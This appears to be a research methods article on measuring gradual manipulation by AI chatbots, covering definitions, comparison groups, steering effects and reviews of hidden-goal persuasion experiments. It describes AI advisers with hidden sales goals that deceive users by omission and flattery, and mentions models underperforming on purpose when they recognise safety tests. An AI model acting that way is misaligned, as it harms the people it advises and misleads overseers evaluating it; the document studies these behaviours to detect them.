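# Measuring gradual AI manipulation: outcome measures that separate it from legitimate persuasion over time

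## What separates manipulation from persuasion, and why an outcome alone does not show it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system manipulates a person when it changes what they believe or do by bypassing or degrading their reasoning. Researchers contrast this with legitimate persuasion, in which a person receives relevant facts and reasons and can weigh them. A chatbot that someone consults for days or weeks can gradually influence them in either way, so measuring manipulation requires separating it from the ordinary effect of learning something. Researchers try to do this by recording people's beliefs, donations, disclosures and trust in the system, and by comparing people whose AI had different instructions.

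Suppose a woman talks with an AI financial adviser five times over two weeks. She rates her willingness to invest in a fund at 40 out of 100 before the first conversation and at 55 after the fifth. In one version, the adviser has no stake in the fund. It explains the charges, the good years and the bad ones, and she finds that the fund suits her better than she had thought. In another version, the company behind the adviser earns a secret commission on each sale and has instructed the AI to sell. The AI describes the good years, leaves out a charge for early withdrawal, and praises her judgement whenever she leans towards buying. Her ratings are the same in both versions, so a researcher who has only those ratings cannot tell which adviser she met.

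### Definitions

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adapts terms that come mostly from philosophy to AI systems that produce text. It defines persuasion as influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, but excludes coercion, which works by threats or irresistible incentives.

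Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that the persuader's goals must be transparent. The person must also be able to understand the facts and reasons, examine them and reject them. El-Sayed and colleagues count a sound argument as disguised manipulation if it uses jargon the listener cannot understand.

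By their definition, manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" the person's decision-making. One such shortcut is weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Someone who plays on another person's guilt may manipulate them without saying anything untrue. The fund-selling AI deceives the woman without stating a falsehood, because its silence about the withdrawal charge leaves her believing there is none.

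Under this definition, manipulation does not have to succeed or harm the person. Popular accounts often fail to separate the manipulative method from the harmful result. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), for example, contrasts an AI that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with an AI that uses fear to push them into a decision that damages their health. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the two with the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend helps her by manipulating her into keeping her resolution. A researcher who looked only for harmful results would miss the friend's manipulation and wrongly flag an honest adviser whose sound recommendation happened to lose money.

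A hidden goal is a belief or action that an AI is trying to bring about without disclosing it to the person. The word "trying" raises the question of whether a language model has intentions. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) avoids this question by treating manipulation as a property of a model's outputs, with no claim about what the model intends or believes. Experimenters can avoid it more easily by writing the goal into the model's instructions, so that they know what it is. A hidden goal does not amount to manipulation on every account, since the commission-earning adviser could, in principle, lay out every relevant fact about the fund. An open goal does not guarantee fair dealing either, since a salesman who announces his commission can still frighten a customer into signing.

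### Rival accounts and what each would have a researcher measure

Philosophers disagree about what all cases of manipulation have in common, and researchers who adopt different accounts will collect different data.

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The textbook example is the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message changes what someone does without any deliberation. A researcher who took this view would test whether the reasons given had any effect, for instance by replacing a strong argument with a weak one in the same warm tone and checking whether people changed their minds just as much. But Noggle explains that charm, nagging and guilt trips do not bypass deliberation completely, so a strict version of the definition excludes nearly all everyday manipulation. A version broad enough to cover every non-rational influence would include graphic warnings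 about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold instead that manipulation is hidden influence that the target does not notice and could not easily notice. For Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield, the manipulator hides an intention, so the target may know that someone is influencing them but be wrong about why. This version fits the fund seller well. Noggle remarks that exaggeration probably works best on people who think they are getting objective advice. The natural way to measure this kind of concealment is to ask people what they think the AI was meant to get them to do, and how, and then compare their answers with its real instructions. But most people would call a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone manipulative, even though the teenager conceals nothing, so a study that measured only awareness would score an AI that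 nagged as harmless.

Other philosophers say the fault in manipulation is indifference to reasons. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Michael Klenk describes it as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator does not care whether the method shows the target any good reason to do what the manipulator wants. Klenk's account suits AI systems because it does not require an intent to deceive. An AI that says whatever sells, true or false, would count as manipulative. Researchers could test for this by giving the AI the same sales goal for a good fund and a bad one, then checking whether its arguments and its customers' beliefs change with the facts. Noggle objects that "reasons" can mean several things (moral or prudential, objective or as the person sees them), so researchers must first decide which reasons count, which is easy when the AI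 hides a fee but much harder when it influences a political opinion.

Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator can succeed by getting someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. If he is right, even a correct final belief does not rule out manipulation by the AI that produced it.

Two more kinds of account treat manipulation as trickery or as pressure. A researcher would look for false beliefs and misplaced emotions to measure trickery, and would record how much people felt they would lose by refusing, or how uncomfortable refusing felt, to measure pressure. Some philosophers have given up on a single definition. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many applied purposes it is enough to identify the specific feature of an influence that looks suspect and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Empirical researchers are probably best off following her. A team that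 counts fear appeals, for example, would still have to argue separately that those appeals amount to manipulation.

### Process, outcome and the two questions

El-Sayed and colleagues divide the harms of persuasion into process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or ability to reason. Outcome harm comes from what the person goes on to believe or do. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone might accept excellent reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation always causes process harm, but not always outcome harm.

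Process measures record what the AI does in the conversation, such as how often it uses manipulative tactics, while outcome measures record changes in the person's beliefs, actions, trust or reliance. Akbulut and colleagues measured belief and behaviour change in a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people. They called the result "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because honest content, as well as manipulative tactics, may have contributed to the change after a conversation.

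For the woman and her fund, then, we need to find out whether she moved further toward the AI's goal than she would have without the AI, and whether the AI influenced her in a way that respected her reasoning.

To find out whether the sales goal changed the customer's rating, a researcher has to compare similar customers of the two advisers. If customers of the disinterested adviser finish at 48 on average and customers of the commission-earning one finish at 55, the sales goal accounts for about seven points. If both groups finish at 55, the goal added nothing to the rating, even if the adviser used manipulative tactics. One customer's rating is not enough to show the effect, because nobody can observe what rating she would have given after five conversations with the other adviser.

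How she came to want to invest is a separate question from whether she changed her mind, and it needs different evidence. A researcher can read the transcripts, ask her whether the fund charges for early withdrawal, or tell her about the commission and see whether she still wants to invest. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other, because a clumsy seller may bully every customer without changing any minds, and an open campaigner with accurate figures may change a great many without wronging anyone.

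Process measures also have a weakness, because they may not carry over from one setting to another. Zaman and colleagues ran six language models through 13,590 simulated scenarios, including bargaining, debate and sales, and ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five tasks. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.055. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales. Each correlation rests on only six models, and no humans took part, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The result still makes it risky to assume that a count of tactics from one kind of conversation holds in another.

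### Why gradual influence is harder to measure

Both questions get harder when the influence stretches over several sessions, meaning separate conversations within one study. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that long interactions, with systems that can use a lot of earlier text, allow persuasion to proceed in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps. The woman's 15-point change averages three points per session. A person's answers on a 100-point scale vary slightly from one time to the next, so a three-point change in one person is easy to mistake for that variation. She may not notice the change either, if she compares how she feels today with how she felt last week.

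Trust grows over the same period. El-Sayed and colleagues note that it makes people readier to accept both good and bad arguments. An adviser who is always right earns that trust honestly. She may accept a claim about the fund in the fifth conversation that she would have questioned in the first, because three or four of the earlier conversations were helpful. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of the whole relationship therefore has to randomly assign each person to one adviser for the entire course, since switching advisers between sessions would interrupt that relationship.

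Meanwhile the woman is also learning from the news, from market moves, and even from the adviser who earns a commission, who tells her many true things, some of them useful. Perhaps nine of her 15 points come from facts she would be glad to have and six from the missing charge. No one can work out that split from one person's ratings, and she could not reliably do it herself.

The researcher's questions also make it harder to tell what caused a change in belief or behaviour. A demand effect is a change in answers or behaviour that occurs because participants have guessed what the researcher expects. Panel conditioning is a change in later answers or behaviour caused by answering earlier surveys. Surveying participants in each of five sessions gives them five chances to guess what the researcher expects and get used to the questions, but a researcher who surveys them only at the end can't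 see how the belief developed.

### Who relies on these measures

AI developers use such measures to decide whether a model is safe to release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under the current version of the policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google labels the level exploratory and calls the research behind it nascent. It has already used the category in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which lists harmful manipulation among the framework's four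 main risk domains. If an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the framework's levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

Akbulut and colleagues read the EU's AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers under the Act, as also defining harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful results. Article 5 of the Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers to test whether a model can cause it, so they measure small changes in belief and behaviour instead. Someone then has to argue that a model that produces these small changes could also cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues also want any test before release to include a measure of process harm,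 because the model's own behaviour is what a developer can reliably observe at that stage.

Safety cases place the heaviest demands on measurement. They are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular deployment will not create unacceptable risk. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes one form, in which the developer argues that the model could not manipulate people successfully even if it tried. The developer can support this directly, by having the model try to manipulate human participants and showing that it fails, or indirectly, by showing that the model lacks a skill that manipulation needs, such as long-range planning or understanding what other people believe and want. Dassanayake and colleagues consider the indirect argument weaker because it assumes that the list of necessary skills is complete.

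For the direct test, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest an example passing standard of 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1 per cent of attempts on each task. By calculation, a developer would need about 4,600 independent attempts per task without a single success to meet it. If each attempt took five sessions with a human participant, the developer would have to run about 23,000 conversations per task, and would be tempted to settle for one short session per person. They also warn that a model that recognises the test may underperform on purpose.

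Even a test of that size can miss manipulation if its outcome measure is insensitive. Suppose a model manipulates nine people in every thousand, and the measure detects one case in ten. The recorded rate is then 0.9 per thousand, just under the limit, so with enough participants the model passes. A developer can be falsely reassured this way without anyone being dishonest. One who tested the fund-selling AI in a single conversation would see an average shift of about three points, could reasonably attribute it to noise, and might then certify that the model cannot manipulate anyone.

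## Comparison groups that isolate the pull of a hidden goal

To measure the effect of an AI's hidden goal, researchers need a comparison group. People in that group might have no conversation with an AI, read prepared information, or talk with an AI that has no goal, the opposite goal, or an openly declared goal. Each comparison controls for different influences, so two teams using the same questionnaire can reach different conclusions about the same AI.

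### What each comparison removes

Suppose that customers of the fund-selling AI raise their willingness to invest by 12 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

A no-contact group answers the same questions at the same times but never talks with an AI. If its average rises by one point because the market rose over the fortnight, the researcher subtracts that point and has 11 left. The subtraction removes the effects of the news, the passage of time and answering a question twice. It also removes regression to the mean, the tendency of people who happened to give an unusually low first answer to move back towards their usual one. The remaining 11 points still include the effect of what the customers learned about charges and past returns.

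A static-information group reads facts in a leaflet or on a set of cards. Subtracting this group's change in ratings removes the effect of learning those facts. The remainder combines the effect of the hidden goal with the ordinary advantages of a conversation, in which customers can ask about their own circumstances and hear more facts than the written material can hold. If the material argues for the fund, it will raise readers' ratings, and the subtraction will remove some of the one-sided influence that the researcher wanted to measure.

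People in a no-goal condition talk with the same AI about the same fund, but the AI isn't trying to sell it. If their ratings rise by two points, the sales goal accounts for the other 10. This comparison removes the effects of both the facts and the conversation, so it comes much closer to isolating the effect of the hidden goal. The no-goal instructions are hard to write because a language model with no instructions about the fund may still lean towards caution or towards whatever the customer seems to want, and "help the customer choose well" is also a goal.

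Researchers don't need to find a neutral AI if they give a second group an AI with the opposite goal, such as persuading customers to leave their money in a savings account. Comparing the two groups then cancels out the effects of whatever both AIs do alike.

In an open-advocate condition, the AI argues for the fund, says that it is doing so, and uses only accurate information. Subtracting the open advocate's effect from that of the AI with the hidden goal leaves the effect of hiding the goal or of using tactics that an honest advocate would not use. Researchers have to decide in advance whether the open advocate may omit the early-withdrawal charge. If it may, the omission affects both groups equally, and the subtraction cancels out a deception that the researchers meant to measure.

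### The steering effect

The steering effect is half the difference in outcome between people whose AI had one goal and people whose AI had the opposite goal, when chance decided who got which. The average of the two groups' changes is the common drift, the movement that both groups share:

steering effect = (average change with goal A − average change with goal B) / 2

common drift = (average change with goal A + average change with goal B) / 2

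Suppose goal A is to sell the fund and goal B is to keep the money in savings. Ratings rise by 12 points with goal A and fall by 8 with goal B. The steering effect is (12 − (−8)) / 2 = 10 points, and the common drift is (12 + (−8)) / 2 = 2 points. The AI's goal moves the average customer's rating 10 points in whichever direction the company chooses, on top of a 2-point rise that would have happened under either goal.

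The no-goal group rose by two points, which confirms this reading because it matches the common drift. If it had risen by six points instead, goal A would have added six points and goal B would have taken away 14. The steering effect would still be 10, but it would be the average of two unequal pulls. This could happen because the arguments for saving are stronger, or because the AI already favours the fund without being told to. A no-goal group is therefore worth having even in a study with opposite goals.

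Comparing opposite goals also requires fewer participants for the same precision. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports belief changes after one conversation with a standard deviation of about 22 points. If σ is that standard deviation and n is the number of people in each group, the standard error of the difference between goal A and no goal is σ√(2/n), while that of the steering effect is half as large, σ/√(2n). With 200 people in each group, these are 2.2 and 1.1 points. A researcher who compared goal A only with no goal would need four times as many people to estimate the same 10 points equally precisely.

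However, the steering effect misses any influence that both AIs have equally. If both flatter their customers, and flattery makes people depend on an adviser whatever it recommends, the extra dependence cancels out. Only a comparison with a no-goal or no-contact group would show it.

### Separating concealment from tactics

Open and honest advocates also steer, so a steering effect of 10 points is not by itself evidence of manipulation. If open advocates for the fund raise ratings by seven points and open advocates for saving lower them by three, their steering effect is five points, and the common drift is still two.

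| AI's instructions | Change with goal A | Change with goal B | Steering effect | Common drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, any tactics | +12 | −8 | 10 | 2 |
| Open advocate, accurate information only | +7 | −3 | 5 | 2 |

An open, accurate advocate would therefore have achieved five of the original 10 points. The other five come from concealment and manipulative tactics together. This comparison cannot separate their effects, because the open advocate differs from the hidden one in both respects.

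A factorial design, which tests every combination of two or more factors, can divide them. The AI either declares its goal or hides it, and it either keeps to accurate information or may also use manipulative tactics. Researchers run each of the four combinations with both goals, which makes eight groups. The steering effects might come out as follows:

| | Accurate information only | Manipulative tactics allowed |
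|---|---|---|
| Goal declared | 5 | 8 |
| Goal hidden | 6 | 10 |

Hiding the goal adds one point when the AI is accurate and two points when it uses tactics, an average of 1.5. The tactics add three points when the goal is disclosed and four when it is hidden, an average of 3.5. The two averages add up to the five points. In this example, the tactics work slightly better when the goal is hidden, perhaps because a customer who knows about the commission discounts the flattery.

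Such a study would need about 6,700 people in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 1.5 points due to concealment, calculated from the spread of answers that Shen and colleagues found. It would need far more people to show that concealment and tactics reinforce each other.

### The Google DeepMind studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of their 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. In the policy studies, participants rated their support for a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In finance they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in health they rated their preference between two invented food supplements.

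The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions. In the explicit steering condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit steering condition, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Both groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The third group turned over information cards instead of talking with an AI.

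The researchers scored belief change in two ways, depending on where a person started. If someone began on the opposite side from the AI's goal, crossing the midpoint of the scale counted as a belief flip. If someone began at the midpoint or on the AI's side, moving at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale counted as belief strengthening. For example, a person who started at 40 and whose model argued for opposition would have to finish at 20 or below.

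They then compared each AI group with the card group using an odds ratio. In the policy studies, 232 of the people who could flip did so after talking with an AI that steered them non-explicitly, and 276 did not (46 per cent flipped, odds of 0.84). In the group that read the cards, 174 flipped and 379 did not (31 per cent flipped, odds of 0.46). Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds of flipping were the same in both groups.

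| Outcome | Policy: explicit | Policy: non-explicit | Finance: explicit | Finance: non-explicit | Health: explicit | Health: non-explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 | 1.39 | 4.76 | 3.53 | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle, such as signing a petition | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

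The AI had its largest effects in finance, where 49 per cent of eligible people strengthened their belief after explicit steering and 17 per cent did so after reading cards. In health, non-explicit steering strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they committed to action more often even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

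The comparison between the two AI groups is the most useful for studying manipulation, because both had a hidden goal but only one was instructed to manipulate. In the policy studies, the researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt and making people doubt the information sources around them. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. Yet in those studies the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. In finance, they differed only in belief strengthening.

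This result suggests that a hidden goal can sway about as many people without instructions to manipulate, at least on public policy, but it does not establish that the tactics had no effect. About 49 per cent of eligible people flipped under explicit steering and 46 per cent under non-explicit steering. By calculation, the true difference could range from about nine points in favour of the manipulative instructions to three points against them. The non-explicit group also saw some manipulation, so the comparison is between more and less manipulation. In health, the instructions did seem to matter, since 55 per cent flipped with them and 41 per cent without. Participants there rated the model without those instructions as less knowledgeable, so the instructions may have changed more than its tactics.

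The count of tactics is uncertain. The language model that counted them agreed with experts on 95 per cent of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set of mostly difficult ones.

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed more in conversations that contained a particular tactic. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change towards the AI's goal, while attacks on an outside group and attempts to make people distrust their sources were associated with more. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and they did not assign tactics at random. A model may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting, in which case guilt would be associated with less change even if it helped a little. Testing whether guilt works would require randomly choosing which conversations allow it and which forbid it.

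### What the cards could and could not control for

The cards in these studies were one-sided. In the policy study, each participant in the card group read six arguments, all for the proposal or all against it. In the finance study, each read three points in favour of one fund and three against the other. The odds ratios therefore compare a one-sided AI with one-sided cards, so they understate the AI's effect relative to no influence.

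The effect of this choice is clearest in health, where the researchers presented the cards as reviews from a focus group and 46 per cent of eligible readers flipped. The odds ratio of 0.79 for the non-explicitly steered model means that it did worse than these persuasive reviews. The ratio is not evidence that the model had no influence on health decisions, since 41 per cent of eligible people flipped after talking with it.

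Comparing the AI with cards may also attribute too much to the hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the AI did so well in finance partly because a conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details. To that extent, the odds ratio of 4.76 reflects learning. Comparing the steered model with a no-goal AI would have removed that part, because participants could have asked either one questions. No human participant talked with a no-goal AI, but the researchers did include one in some simulated conversations, where a second language model played the participant. Manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9 per cent of its responses, compared with 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering and 64.5 per cent under explicit steering. Those figures describe the model's conduct, so they don't show how far a goal-free Gemini would have moved a person.

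The studies gave the model opposite goals, having it argue for a proposal with some participants and against it with others. If chance decided the direction, as it did for the cards, one could calculate a steering effect in points from the data. The published analysis instead pools the two directions and counts people who crossed a threshold, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip while a move from 10 to 49 does not.

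Each participant saw a petition that matched their own final belief, whether or not that belief matched the model's goal. Akbulut and colleagues nevertheless describe this outcome as the odds of signing a petition aligned with the model's goal. If an AI argued for facial recognition and the participant finished the conversation opposed to it, she would see a petition against the technology, and signing it would go against the AI's goal.

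The meaning of the petition result depends on which signatures the researchers counted, and the description of the method doesn't make this clear. The published totals cover all 3,603 people in the policy studies, including those who ended up disagreeing with the AI. If every signature counted, the odds ratio of 1.34 shows that people were more likely to act after talking with the AI (40 per cent signed after explicit steering and 34 per cent after the cards), but not that they acted in line with its goal. If only signatures in the AI's direction counted, the outcome does track the goal, but it partly repeats the belief measure. The same doubt applies to donations, which were fictitious and went to an organisation on the participant's own side, and to the finance and health tasks, where people acted on whichever option they had finally chosen. A cleaner test would offer everyone the same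 two petitions, one for the proposal and one against, and subtract signatures against the AI's goal from signatures for it.

For these reasons, Akbulut and colleagues accurately named their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". Each participant also had only one conversation, so the results concern quick influence. Studying steering that builds up over several sessions would require measuring participants repeatedly.

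### Studies with a neutral AI

Two smaller experiments did compare a hidden-goal AI with a neutral one, and both used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

Shen and colleagues recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK for a study they call PUPPET. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with an AI for five to 10 rounds. Before and after the discussion, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as "investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments." Some participants talked to an AI with a harmful hidden incentive, such as selling something or making the user dependent on it. Others talked to one with a prosocial hidden incentive, such as encouraging the user's independence. The rest talked to a neutral assistant instructed to give balanced pros and cons and not to push. Each kind of AI had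 one version that used the participant's personal profile and one that didn't, which made six groups.

Human raters read a small sample of the conversations and confirmed that the AI had followed its instructions. On average, they scored its pursuit of a hidden incentive at 4.5 out of 5 in the four hidden-goal groups and 1.4 in the two neutral groups. This check is worth making in any such experiment, because a model that ignores its goal will produce a steering effect near zero even if people are easy to steer.

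The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high with a harmful incentive (odds ratio 2.01). Shen and colleagues do not name the comparison group. If it was the prosocial groups, the ratio compares two roughly opposite goals. If it included the neutral groups, the ratio falls somewhere between that comparison and one with no goal. The prosocial goal is also not an exact opposite of the harmful one. An AI that encourages users to be independent might have no reason to argue against the statement that "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", which participants rated when they asked about loneliness.

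Their main measure of belief change is the average absolute change, which ignores direction and was nearly 16 points. In the worked example above, a customer who moves up 12 points and one who moves down eight would average 10 on this measure, even if both had talked with an AI that had no goal. The effect size that Shen and colleagues report implies an average change of only about three points across all six groups when direction is taken into account.

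The same limitation affects another of their findings. They applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the transcripts, which gave nine scores for each conversation. Only one score, a general rating of how persuasive the AI was, correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and only weakly (0.14). This fits the weak link between tactics and outcomes in the Google DeepMind studies. But the size of the change ignores its direction, so a tactic that reliably moved people towards the AI's goal could still show no correlation if people exposed to other tactics moved just as far in scattered directions.

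PUPPET cannot separate concealment from tactics either. Before every reply, the hidden-goal AI received three manipulative tactics and could use one of them or none. The neutral AI received no tactics, so comparing the two measures the combined effect of the goal, the concealment and the tactics.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to separating tactics from the goal. They asked 233 people to imagine seeking an AI's advice in three scenarios, concerning either purchases or emotional difficulties. Each scenario had four options, one that was best for the user and three that were harmful in different ways. A cheap fitness tracker, for example, might need a subscription that would eventually exceed the user's budget. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least 10 turns. They talked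 with a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, or an agent with the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the hidden-goal agent, 41.5 per cent when it also had the list of strategies, and 12.8 per cent with the neutral agent. For purchases, the paper's abstract reports 62.3 per cent with the hidden-goal agent and 35.8 per cent with the neutral one, but its results section reports 61.4 and 28.3 per cent, so the gap is either 26.5 or 33.1 percentage points. Either set of figures implies that a substantial share of the harmful switches would have happened without a hidden goal.

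Sabour and colleagues suspect that a bias in the model led people to harmful options even in the neutral group, and they list this as a limitation. The harmful options may also have been tempting in themselves, or people may have changed their minds on a second reading. A no-contact group that rated the options twice would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

Sabour and colleagues' neutral agent also differed from the one in PUPPET, because they told it to act for the user's benefit. People who talked with it about purchases switched to the best option in 31.7 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent for the hidden-goal agent. Comparing the two agents therefore measures the effect of losing good advice as well as the effect of receiving bad advice. That is useful for a regulator who wants to know what users lose when a company corrupts an honest assistant, but it exaggerates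 the pull of the hidden goal on someone who would otherwise have had no adviser.

Adding the list of strategies made almost no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option, which resembles the result from Google DeepMind's policy studies. But the hidden-goal agent without the list still had some tactics, because it was instructed to consider the participant's personality and its associated vulnerabilities before each reply. It was also awarded points for success. The study had about 39 people for each agent in each kind of scenario, so it could also have missed a moderate difference.

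The concealment was also incomplete. In their comments on the purchase scenarios, 13.2 per cent of people who met the hidden-goal agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9 per cent of those whose agent had the list of strategies and nobody in the neutral group. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives, so more people may have noticed without mentioning it. The strategies may have made some arguments more effective while making the agent's motive more obvious to other participants, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

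None of these studies included an open advocate, so their results fit two explanations. The AI may have moved people mainly by arguing fluently for one side, which it could also have done with its goal declared, or mainly because people trusted advice they would have doubted had they known its purpose. Sabour and colleagues could have tested this by adding a group whose agent announced that it was promoting the subscription tracker and then described the fees accurately. If people had still chosen the tracker in about 60 per cent of cases, concealment would explain little of their choice.

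## Self-reported attitudes and beliefs

Most of these experiments ask people to rate a belief before and after they talk with an AI. Even with a good comparison group, the result depends on how researchers turn each pair of ratings into a score, because different scoring methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

### Single ratings and scales

A single-item measure is one rating, such as willingness to invest in a fund from 0 to 100. It takes seconds, so researchers can repeat it in every session, but one answer contains a lot of random variation. A multi-item scale averages the answers to several questions about the same attitude. If the random part of each answer has a standard deviation of 10 points and is unrelated to the others, the random part of a four-item average has a standard deviation of 5 points.

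A single item can also be ambiguous. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) had 2,306 Americans rate their preference in the 2024 presidential election from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who peer-reviewed the paper, pointed out that a rating of 50 could mean equal support for the two candidates, equal dislike or a lack of interest in both. Someone who moves from 80 to 70 may like Trump less or Harris more. They also wondered whether forcing people to rate the candidates against each other had inflated the effect.

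However, adding questions can hide a narrow effect. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate, on nine-point scales, how immoral certain acts were and how much punishment they deserved. When a chatbot argued for leniency, immorality ratings fell by about half a point, but punishment ratings did not change significantly. Averaging the two questions would have shown a smaller effect and obscured the fact that it was largely confined to the judgement the chatbot was instructed to change. Hidden goals are often this narrow. For example, the company behind the fund-selling AI needs customers to like one fund, and its success might barely change their scores on a broad scale of attitudes to investing.

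### Change scores and adjustment for the baseline

The simplest score is the difference between the second rating and the first. The main alternative is a regression that predicts the second rating from the first rating and from which AI the person met:

final rating = a + b × first rating + effect × (1 if the AI had the hidden goal, 0 if not)

Suppose that, by chance, customers of the hidden-goal adviser start at 40 on average and finish at 52, while those of the no-goal adviser start at 44 and finish at 50. Comparing only the final ratings gives an effect of two points, which doesn't account for the hidden-goal group's lower start. Comparing changes gives 12 − 6 = 6 points, which assumes that the whole four-point deficit would have lasted. But some of a chance deficit usually disappears through regression to the mean. If b is 0.7, 2.8 of the four points would be expected to last, so the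 regression estimate of the effect is 2 + 2.8 = 4.8 points.

When chance decides who meets which AI, all three methods give the right answer on average over many repetitions of the experiment. They differ in precision. If the ratings have the same variance both times, and r is the correlation between a person's first and second ratings, the error variances compare as follows, with the variance of a single rating set to 1:

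| Score | Error variance | If r = 0.8 | If r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rating only | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change score | 2(1 − r) | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Adjusted for the first rating | 1 − r² | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The number of participants a study needs rises in proportion to the variance of its effect estimate. Adjusting for the first rating is never less precise than using change scores or ignoring the first rating. Change scores are less precise than ignoring the first rating when the correlation between the first and later ratings is below 0.5, which can easily happen when the sessions are weeks apart. Without random assignment, the adjusted and unadjusted estimates can disagree however many people take part, and either could be biased.

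Nai and Vargiu asked for a simple regression of this kind, in which the AI's effect could also vary with a voter's starting preference. That matters near the ends of a scale, since someone who starts at 98 can rise by only two points. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, talking with a chatbot that supported a person's existing choice had little effect. This may partly reflect a ceiling effect, because committed supporters had little room to rise.

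### Flips, shifts and confidence

Instead of counting belief flips across the midpoint, researchers can measure the shift, the distance a person moves. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, define both formally. They subtract 50 from each rating, so that a positive number means agreement and a negative one disagreement. If x₁ and x₂ are the ratings before and after, and a is +1 when the AI supports the statement and −1 when it opposes it, then

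flip = 1 if x₁ × x₂ < 0, and 0 otherwise

shift = a × (x₂ − x₁)

With an AI that opposes the statement, three people might respond like this:

| Rating before and after | Shift towards the AI | Flip | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 52 | 8 | No | Weakening |
| 52 to 48 | 4 | Yes | Flip |
| 40 to 25 | 15 | No | Reinforcement |

A researcher who counts flips would conclude that the AI influenced only the second person, who moved least. The flip does matter if that person has to vote yes or no the next day, but counting flips is a poor way to measure gradual influence. A customer who starts at 62 and loses three points in each of five sessions ends at 47, falling below 50 only in the fifth. The researcher would record no influence for four sessions and then attribute the whole change to the last one. The belief-flip odds ratios of Akbulut and colleagues have the same limitation.

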